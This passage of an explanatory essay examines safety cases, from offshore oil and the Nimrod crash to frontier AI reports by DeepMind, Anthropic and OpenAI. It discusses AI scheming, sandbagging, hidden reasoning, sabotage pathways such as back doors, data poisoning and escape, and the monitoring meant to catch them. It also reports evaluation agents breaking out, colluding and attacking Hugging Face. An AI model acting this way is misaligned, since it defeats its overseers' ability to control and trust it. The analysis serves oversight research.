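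HSE also reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but it came from risk estimates in a limited number of the safety cases themselves, and some managers doubted how much to rely on such estimates. The effect of the regulations is also hard to separate from that of the disaster and the inquiry. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report.

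The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up its safety case with a Ministry of Defence team in 2004 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he recalled that the exercise had produced a large amount of paper stating that the aircraft was safe but had missed obvious risks.

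The reviewers failed too. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's findings that the ministry's team didn't read BAE's reports carefully, never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and signed off the work when it clearly shouldn't have. Requiring a party to show that its system is safe does little good if reviewers approve the case without checking it.

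Hawkins reports that Haddon-Cave thought a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. But he wanted these cases to be about managing risk instead of assuming safety, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the qualities he wanted them to have, such as being succinct and "home-grown".

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

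Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, was more sceptical. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) became the best-known criticism of the method, and she summarised her reasons in a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Her main reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is, and their reviewers have the same bias.

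Leveson also doubts that regulators can handle safety cases, because each company chooses its own argument and officials must be able to judge any method a company might use. Britain and Norway each had roughly one inspector or compliance official per offshore installation, while the US had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She prefers specific rules that are based on past accidents and need fewer staff to enforce. She notes that civil aviation, which relies on such rules, has one of the best safety records.

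Finally, she thinks there is little objective evidence that safety cases work better than the alternatives.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime, disputes Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He objects that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so they can't show whether it helped. He also quotes a 2003 study for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing a case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically.

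Wilkinson would counter confirmation bias with a strong regulator that rigorously challenges each case. This is convincing for a country that has one, but it does not address Leveson's point about staff. Others on the mailing list questioned whether the problem is specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias, and another engineer thought it affected every kind of regulation. They have a point, but someone checking whether a door meets a specified width has less room for bias than someone judging a long argument. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that writing a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

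Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are researchers at the University of York, where much of the work on safety cases began. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, they concede that the worry about bias is credible and call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", though they reject the criticism that companies only ever write safety cases after finishing the design. They think researchers should compare safety cases with rival methods, including strict rules, because the same effort might do more good elsewhere. Hawkins's later paper tries to reduce the bias by changing how people write a case. After adding each layer of claims, the writers must look for reasons to doubt it before they continue, and an independent reviewer examines the result.

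For AI, Leveson's criticism of safety cases is stronger than her alternative. Her alternative, rules based on past accidents, requires a history of accidents with similar systems, which new kinds of AI agent don't have. Wilkinson makes a similar point about offshore oil, where he thinks rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in technology. The best response to the bias she criticizes is probably to pay someone to argue the other side and give the reviewer the power to refuse approval.

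### What AI safety researchers have missed

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), another paper from York, argues that researchers who write about safety cases for the most capable AI have borrowed the idea without much of the practice behind it. This undermines their reason for using safety cases, which is often that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them.

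Their most important complaint is that much of the AI work asks whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas engineers in those industries start the case early in the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues point to aerospace, where a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly record why it removed dangerous material from the training data.

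They also object to how researchers choose which harms to consider. Clymer and colleagues cover only catastrophes, but the same fault in a model's goals could cause a small harm in one setting and a catastrophe in another. It would be odd to treat the fault as a hazard only once the expected damage reached billions of dollars. In another example, they found a claim that a system posed no risk of a new type of cyberattack, supported by evidence but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The email case shows why the missing argument matters, since its first defeater broke only the argument and left all the evidence intact.

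Their objection to "risk cases" is weaker. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a risk case alongside each safety case, which would put the AI system "on trial". Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was a better version of the safety case, whereas a trial needs a second document written to argue against the first. The ministry's decision is little evidence of whether adding a second document would work, and doing so would directly address the bias that Leveson describes.

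Feakins and colleagues also want a named "risk owner" to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. They think this helps with existential catastrophes, whose severity would otherwise seem infinite. But this comparison, like the threshold formula, doesn't work when the loss is infinite, so the owner would still need an explicit limit on the probability of catastrophe.

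## The safety cases written so far for frontier AI models

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published an argument that a particular frontier model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by working against its developer. OpenAI has published guidelines on what such an argument should contain before the company continues training a model. Such an argument carries a burden of proof only if its failure would have led someone to keep the model out.

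### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They claimed that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.
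2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the first step with earlier papers and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on proxy tasks, which it made public. The argument doesn't require proving that the model has good goals, which would be harder. It also seems to have a margin of safety, because the model needs to lack only one of the two abilities. Suppose DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If the judgements were independent, DeepMind could be 98% sure that the model lacks at least one. But if a model could cause severe harm without stealth, the evidence about stealth would be irrelevant, and the figure would fall to 80%.

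Much of the criticism in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) concerns the first step. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, whose co-inventor Robin Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, and had limited contact with DeepMind. To counter confirmation bias, they followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

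Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm". In other work, DeepMind had defined it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society agrees, the developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers. For their review, they counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

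They then looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change to a powerful system was enough to cause the harm because the ordinary checks failed.

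Both incidents were accidents, and Knight's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike incident alone undermines one of DeepMind's supporting claims, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The incident doesn't show that a scheming model could easily do the same, since the model would still have to know which change would cause the damage and have the access to make it. How much stealth a model needs seems to depend mostly on what it can access.

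DeepMind's safety case didn't make clear what it covered. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The scope matters because a model that edits Android's code might cause an outage like CrowdStrike's in 2024, which a model that summarises papers for one team could hardly do.

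Barrett and colleagues thought the evidence for the second step gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in deployment, a problem familiar from other tests. The awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Two reviewers also tried weighing the evidence formally, as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They found the thinking this required valuable, but the results were not directly useful. The search for counterexamples seems to have achieved more.

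Another worry is that the case will stop being valid, and that DeepMind is hastening this, because situational awareness makes a model more useful and developers are working to increase it. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind had listed some defeaters and judged that the argument would hold for the near future anyway, but it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

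Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether DeepMind used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or wrote it purely as research. The reviewers praise it as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and some of these gaps are forgivable if it was research. The missing definition is much more serious if the decision rested on the case, because nobody could have said what result would have ruled out deployment.

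The reviewers also had to come up with their own definition of severe harm, describe the system and work out how it might cause a disaster. They note that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing material. A regulator applying default-deny could do that, but critics of a published paper have to supply what is missing themselves.

### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4

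Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published a *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on it in October. Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model taking misaligned actions on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm that people deliberately cause with the model.

Samuel Bowman, one of the authors, described the work in a talk. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, said that they called it a risk report because "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety hasn't reached. They had originally expected to make three largely independent arguments, each of which would show that the model was safe. They dropped this plan because none of the three was strong enough:

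| Argument | Intended claim | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model isn't able to commit catastrophic sabotage | Without monitoring, models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" |
| Alignment | The model would never intend to | Nobody could rule out rare lapses in unusual situations |
| Control | Anthropic would notice an attempt and stop it | No leading developer had all the monitoring this requires |

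The plan was attractive because one or even two of the arguments could have failed without undermining the conclusion. The argument Anthropic eventually made has no such redundancy. It relies on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic warns that the risk could increase substantially if any one of these weakened substantially.

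The report covers nine pathways to catastrophe, including doing deliberately poor work on safety research, hiding back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping from the company's computers and sabotaging decisions in a major government. For each pathway, it explains in a few pages why the risk was low. A reader can check this kind of argument more easily than a general claim that the model is safe, but the argument depends on the list leaving out no important pathway. Bowman said the team kept refining the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out these nine would rule out sabotage more broadly.

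Three claims about Opus 4 support most of the analysis: it is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. One test of the second claim gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without being caught. When Opus 4 was allowed to reason in writing first, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic acknowledged that better prompting might noticeably improve the model's performance on such tests.

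Anthropic found this evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would require long, reliable and concealed effort, but less so about harms that a single action could cause. CrowdStrike's faulty update was a single action, so this is much the same weakness that Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's argument. Anthropic at least acknowledged the weakness and looked at each pathway separately. It was least able to rule out the model leaking Anthropic's secrets to damage the company, the pathway it also considered furthest removed from a catastrophe.

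Two teams reviewed the report. An internal Anthropic group that tests the company's safety arguments had access to the same information, checked the facts and wrote a critique, which disagreed with some of the framing but not with the conclusion. The other team, METR, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and, according to Bowman, has no financial relationship with Anthropic. It read the unredacted report, received internal documents and questioned key employees.

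METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low. It mainly disagrees with Anthropic about what a model can do without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with a deceptive motive would probably have revealed it in its written reasoning or behaviour. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't expose. Anthropic's own account of the training gives some reason for concern, because the company had applied pressure that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. METR still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

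Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that pretending to be unreliable would rarely help a misaligned model, because people give an unreliable model less access. METR replied that a model with long-term goals might accept less access now if this misled researchers about how fast models were improving and left it better placed later. METR seems right that the incentive could run either way, so the argument from incentives adds little. Anthropic's better evidence is that Opus 4 fitted a long trend of gradual improvement. That trend would be misleading only if models had jumped from real unreliability to being both highly reliable and good at faking unreliability.

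Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three and nine. These counts measure improvement only roughly, because some of the remaining issues were new. METR also judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable and persuaded the company to say more about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability since an earlier model. But readers can't see Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of assumptions, so they have to trust METR on those.

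None of this determined whether the public could use the model. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was not capable enough to need such an argument under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on precautions for more capable models. The report was therefore "not currently load-bearing", and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a post summarising the work, describes it as practice for possible future obligations. By then Opus 4 had been available for five months, and Anthropic had released two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report explicitly didn't cover. Anthropic saw the newer models' awareness of being tested as a warning sign that models might soon be able to subvert its assessments.

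Both reviews were easy cases because few people expected the model to cause a catastrophe. That made it a sensible model to practise on, but the reviews don't show how reviewers would behave if the danger were plausible and a commercially important launch depended on their answer.

### Anthropic's reports in 2026

In his talk, Bowman said that Anthropic had just committed to writing a report like this for every future model that advances the frontier. METR next reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and a second review covers a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. In both reviews, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. When METR (2026) released the reviews on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March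 version, and it promised another review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinions.

Anthropic also published a broader document, *Risk Report: February 2026*, with a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR again wrote two reviews, one of the section as it stood on 27 April and one that took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises the use of a staff survey, because METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to similar questions are hard to get. METR also thought the overall argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

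In the second objection, as in the CrowdStrike one, the developer argued that its model lacked the high level of ability a danger requires, and the reviewers replied that a lower level might be enough. If AI doubled the speed of a laboratory that still needed all its researchers, full automation would be the wrong thing to test for. The assumption about how much ability a danger requires is probably the first thing to challenge in an inability argument, because better tests of the model can't correct it.

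After the pilot, the voluntary exercise became a standing commitment, its subject widened from sabotage to other risks, and METR began reviewing successive versions. The reports still become outdated quickly. METR notes that the claims about automated research apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so not to Claude Mythos Preview. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical review, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

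### OpenAI's guidelines for training

DeepMind's and Anthropic's documents mainly cover what a finished model might do in use. A model can also do serious damage while its developer is still testing it, as became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack.

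Developers run such evaluations to get evidence for later decisions, so collecting that evidence had itself become dangerous. An admission decision made only at public release would have come too late. Putting a capable model into a test environment needs its own admission decision and a claim to defend, such as that the agents can't get out. A written safety case might not have revealed that this claim was false, but someone would have had to state it and explain why they believed it.

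OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first response to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access, then worked out job by job which ones could safely resume. This applied default-deny to work that had previously been allowed. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It slowed down because of the break-in and because of preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

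OpenAI's new monitoring system puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue an activity after an alarm. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 28 September, OpenAI set out a more general approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. A team could therefore meet the proposed requirement with a document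 that falls short of a full safety case.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes what the documentation should cover. The training team has to explain how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. For example, it should find and fix training tasks that a model can score well on by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. It should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training stops automatically.

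Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. After that, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. A plan should be ready for pausing all affected training if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

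The dissent is similar to the second document that Clymer and colleagues recommended, and it directly addresses Leveson's worry about bias. The guidelines also resemble the proposal for a named risk owner. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the senior managers in charge of a training run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take this into account.

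Giving each reviewer a veto makes the standard of proof much stricter. Suppose three reviewers each independently object to 70% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. A rule that lets any one of them veto a run would stop about 97% of dangerous runs and 27% of safe ones, compared with about 78% and 3% under majority vote. The veto is the better rule when a dangerous run would do far more harm than delaying a safe one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the three reviewers work for the same company, read the same document and are likely to miss some of the same things.

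They also share an employer with the person writing the dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They urged OpenAI to keep its September commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and they deny having acted outside the company's norms. Even so, written dissent in OpenAI's system depends on employees believing that they can object without losing their jobs.

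Auditors who don't depend on OpenAI for their careers would help. Under the guidelines, auditors should have enough access to check whether a case is valid, but only the company's leaders have the veto. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the same time and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Nuclear operators have to satisfy an outside regulator as well as their own managers.

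OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company now manages a model from training to release. It divides the process into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. This makes sense because each stage gives the model more access, and an argument that justifies a sealed test environment may not justify connecting the model to the company's code. Training now takes place without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

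Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average during its accident, so at that rate a halt within 35 seconds would have limited the loss to about $6 million. But someone first has to order the halt. In August, OpenAI's target was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to decide. Knight's accident lasted 45 minutes, less than the hour allowed for those two steps, so for fast-moving harms the automatic stops matter more than the speed of the manual one.

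### What the cases have changed

The clearest practical benefits so far have come from writing a safety case. Bowman said that the Anthropic team discovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although it mattered to two or three of the nine pathways. They also found that an interpretability method the company had not been prioritising could greatly strengthen part of the argument. They spent much of their time asking who would notice if the model did something strange, whom those people would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Some British oil companies had benefited in a similar way.

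No safety case is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model from being admitted. Anthropic's pilot came after the release, and the role of DeepMind's case is unknown. OpenAI did stop work several times in 2026, but not because reviewers rejected a case. The pauses in July and August followed the break-in and the evidence about Astra's abilities. OpenAI says it paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

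The closest example of a refusal for lack of proof is OpenAI's decision in August to put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". The lack of evidence was enough to stop an expensive run, as default-deny requires. But OpenAI made that decision six weeks before it published its guidelines, and it didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

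Some refusals may have happened in private. If a team can't make a convincing case, it will presumably change the model or postpone the launch, and the public will see only the version that succeeded. A developer might therefore publish a favourable case whether or not its model was safe, so readers have to rely on the details and the outside reviews.

Developers could make their cases more informative by publishing how many runs or releases their reviewers had vetoed, with sensitive details removed. They could also state before testing which results would lead them to reject the model, so that outsiders could check the decision against those criteria. Developers could take both steps with current science, but they would have to be willing to let others see when a case had failed.

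## Who produces the proof and who pays for it

Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 took about six months and involved consulting hundreds of people, for a model that few expected to cause a catastrophe. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro took about four person-months. Someone would have to pay for work like this if a rule required it before every admission.

Monitoring a component adds a cost for as long as the component runs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a job needs, because it checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, a training run that used $100 million of computing would now use about $120 million. But going without monitoring can cost more. According to OpenAI's chief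 scientist, the monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Delays, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in August, also cause losses. Customers bear some of these losses because they get the finished model later, so a developer's own accounts understate the total.

Finally, people often have to repeat work. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice because Anthropic had revised it. Repetition is a much bigger problem among integrators, who may each test the same model because they can't see or don't trust each other's results.

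### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take exactly those precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

Courts had already been comparing the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Calabresi asked a different question, which was who among several parties should have to think about precautions in the first place.

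For AI, the cheapest avoider depends on the failure. One example is the coding agent that edited files outside its assigned folder. The developer could train it to stay inside, but training might not remove the behaviour completely. Each firm could enforce the limit with its own file permissions, which might take an hour. Or the developer could ship the agent with those permissions already set, which might take an engineer a few days but would save a thousand firms an hour each. The developer is then the cheapest avoider, even though the fix doesn't change the model.

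A hospital that connects a model to its drug pumps is a different case, because the hospital knows the maximum safe dose and can set the pumps to block any higher dose.

Users can easily avoid a few harms, for example by not pasting a password into a chat. But they can't find out whether a model leaks what they type, and a thousand users who each tried would put in far more total effort than one developer. People who have never used the component are even less able to protect themselves. Someone whose medical records leak from a hospital's new assistant could hardly have prevented it. Default-allow is therefore hardest to justify when it leaves these people to prove the harm.

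The principle doesn't settle who should judge the evidence or who finally pays for it. The developer may be able to produce test results at the lowest cost, but it also has the strongest reason to present them favourably. If it has paying customers, it can recover the cost through its prices, which a volunteer who publishes a free tool can't do.

### One proof or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 integrators use the same model and each spends 0.5 units testing it, for a total of 500. If the developer could do the same testing once for 10 units, total spending would fall by 490. The developer's proof would break even if it spared only 20 integrators the work. But no integrator would spend 10 to save 0.5, so either the developer has to produce the proof or the integrators have to pool their money, at 0.01 each.

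Repeated testing is partly wasteful, but it can catch flaws that a single test would miss. If each of the 1,000 integrators ran a test with an independent 1% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one would almost certainly find it. Those that missed it would benefit only if an integrator that found it told them.

The saving also depends on whether the developer's proof holds for everyone who relies on it. Suppose 100 integrators rely on the proof but give the model access that the developer never tested, so the proof doesn't hold for them. If each suffers an expected loss of more than 4.9 units as a result, their combined losses exceed the saving of 490.

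A better plan is for all 1,000 integrators to spend 0.05 units each checking whether their use matches the conditions of the proof, and for the 100 whose use doesn't match to run their own tests. The total is 10 + 50 + 50 = 110, still far below 500. But integrators can do this check only if the developer has written the conditions down.

### RobotCorp tries to reuse DeepMind's case

Stephen Barrett, who led the outside review of DeepMind's case, later studied with colleagues whether a customer could rely on that case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to speed up software development. Four people, with backgrounds including safety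 engineering and philosophy, spent 12 weeks playing the experts who write RobotCorp's safety case and the managers who rely on it.

RobotCorp already had an adequate safety case for code written by people, so the team only had to cover what the agent changed. They hoped to use DeepMind's argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, but found three problems with it.

The argument covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. Barrett and colleagues therefore think it was a control argument, although DeepMind had called it an inability argument. A customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's code reviewers and security staff.

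The second problem was that the earlier reviewers had taken "severe harm" to include losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp could accept no more than $10 million in losses, no deaths and at most one casualty. An agent that could never cause a billion-dollar disaster might still write code that makes a robot arm hit someone. The third problem was that DeepMind and the reviewers had listed defeaters that nobody had resolved.

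The team responded by limiting the agent to product developers and keeping it away from the safety engineers' own systems, although RobotCorp had wanted it for general use. They also withdrew the assumption that oversight designed for employees works equally well on an AI, because nobody had measured whether it does.

They designed new controls to replace it. Software would block any change that didn't match an approved request. Several checking tools, chosen to have different blind spots, would run where the agent couldn't alter them. Another check would examine the agent's changes together, in case it had spread an attack over several harmless-looking edits. Two people would review safety-relevant changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. If harmful code still got through, physical limits would restrict what the robot could do.

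The case aimed to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. The team allotted half of this risk to deliberate misuse by people, a quarter to the agent's mistakes, and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. By the rule of three, RobotCorp would need about 120,000 three-month periods without such harm, or 30,000 years of use, to show by testing alone that the risk from scheming was below its limit. It would have to rely on evidence about the controls instead, but the draft shows that it had not yet gathered any.

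So the team asked RobotCorp's head of product development to decide whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence, leaving the decision about deploying the agent for a later meeting. If the company changed its mind about the spending, it could stop.

The trial was a role-play, so it can't show whether the controls would work. The team also hadn't derived the 1 in 10,000 target. They didn't compare the cost of the controls with the time the agent would save, although a real manager would need that comparison before spending anything. When they checked their draft against British guidance on disloyal employees, they found they had overlooked the possibility that the agent might influence RobotCorp's staff.

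Still, the trial gives an idea of what integrators face. RobotCorp had a published safety case from its supplier, which is more than most integrators have, and after 12 weeks it had a plan for producing its own.

### Component safety cases

Engineers in other industries deal with this problem by writing safety cases for components. Each one supports a claim about a part before anyone knows which product it will go into, and states the assumptions of use under which the claim holds. Barrett and colleagues point to the safety manuals that accompany industrial parts under IEC 61508, and to similar arrangements for cars and railways.

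For the coding agent, the assumptions might be that the firm runs a particular version, gives it no network access, and has a second person check every change. The developer would have to show that the agent is safe under those conditions, and each firm would have to show that it meets them. If a firm later connected the agent to its email, the firm would know that the developer's claim no longer applied.

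Barrett and colleagues also want developers to describe how the model can fail and how a scheming model might attack, so that integrators don't have to work this out themselves. They want developers to supply test results, tied to a specific configuration of the model, that show how capable an opponent the integrator's controls must withstand.

The most useful component case would be a true inability argument, because it would hold regardless of the customer's oversight. Barrett and colleagues doubt that such arguments will remain possible for the most capable models. An argument that the model is aligned, and so wouldn't cause harm in any setting, would also transfer between customers, but they know of no such argument. That leaves customers to write control arguments, which depend most on their own setup.

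Developers can also abuse stated assumptions. A developer could write "a qualified person must verify every output", knowing that no customer will do it, and then blame the customer for any accident. Whoever reviews a component case should therefore ask whether ordinary customers can meet its conditions, and what the component would do if they didn't.

### Who pays the assessor

If developers produce most of the evidence, someone else has to check it. Philanthropists and the developers themselves now fund most of this checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may become rubber stamps, as it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. This can happen without corruption, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to resolve doubts in the client's favour.

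An experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

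Assessors can refuse developers' money. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, took no payment for auditing DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. Other funders have interests too. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI received a donation from an insurer that specialises in AI, and insurers may require audits before they cover AI companies. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate estimate of risk, but only for losses it would have to pay.

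An assessor that takes no money from the developer can still depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessment is voluntary, so an assessor may avoid findings that could lead the developer to deny it access to the next model.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its work from inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms Transluce accepted. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It will charge no fee, and OpenAI will pay for the computing. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access.

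Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the full report and can hear complaints.
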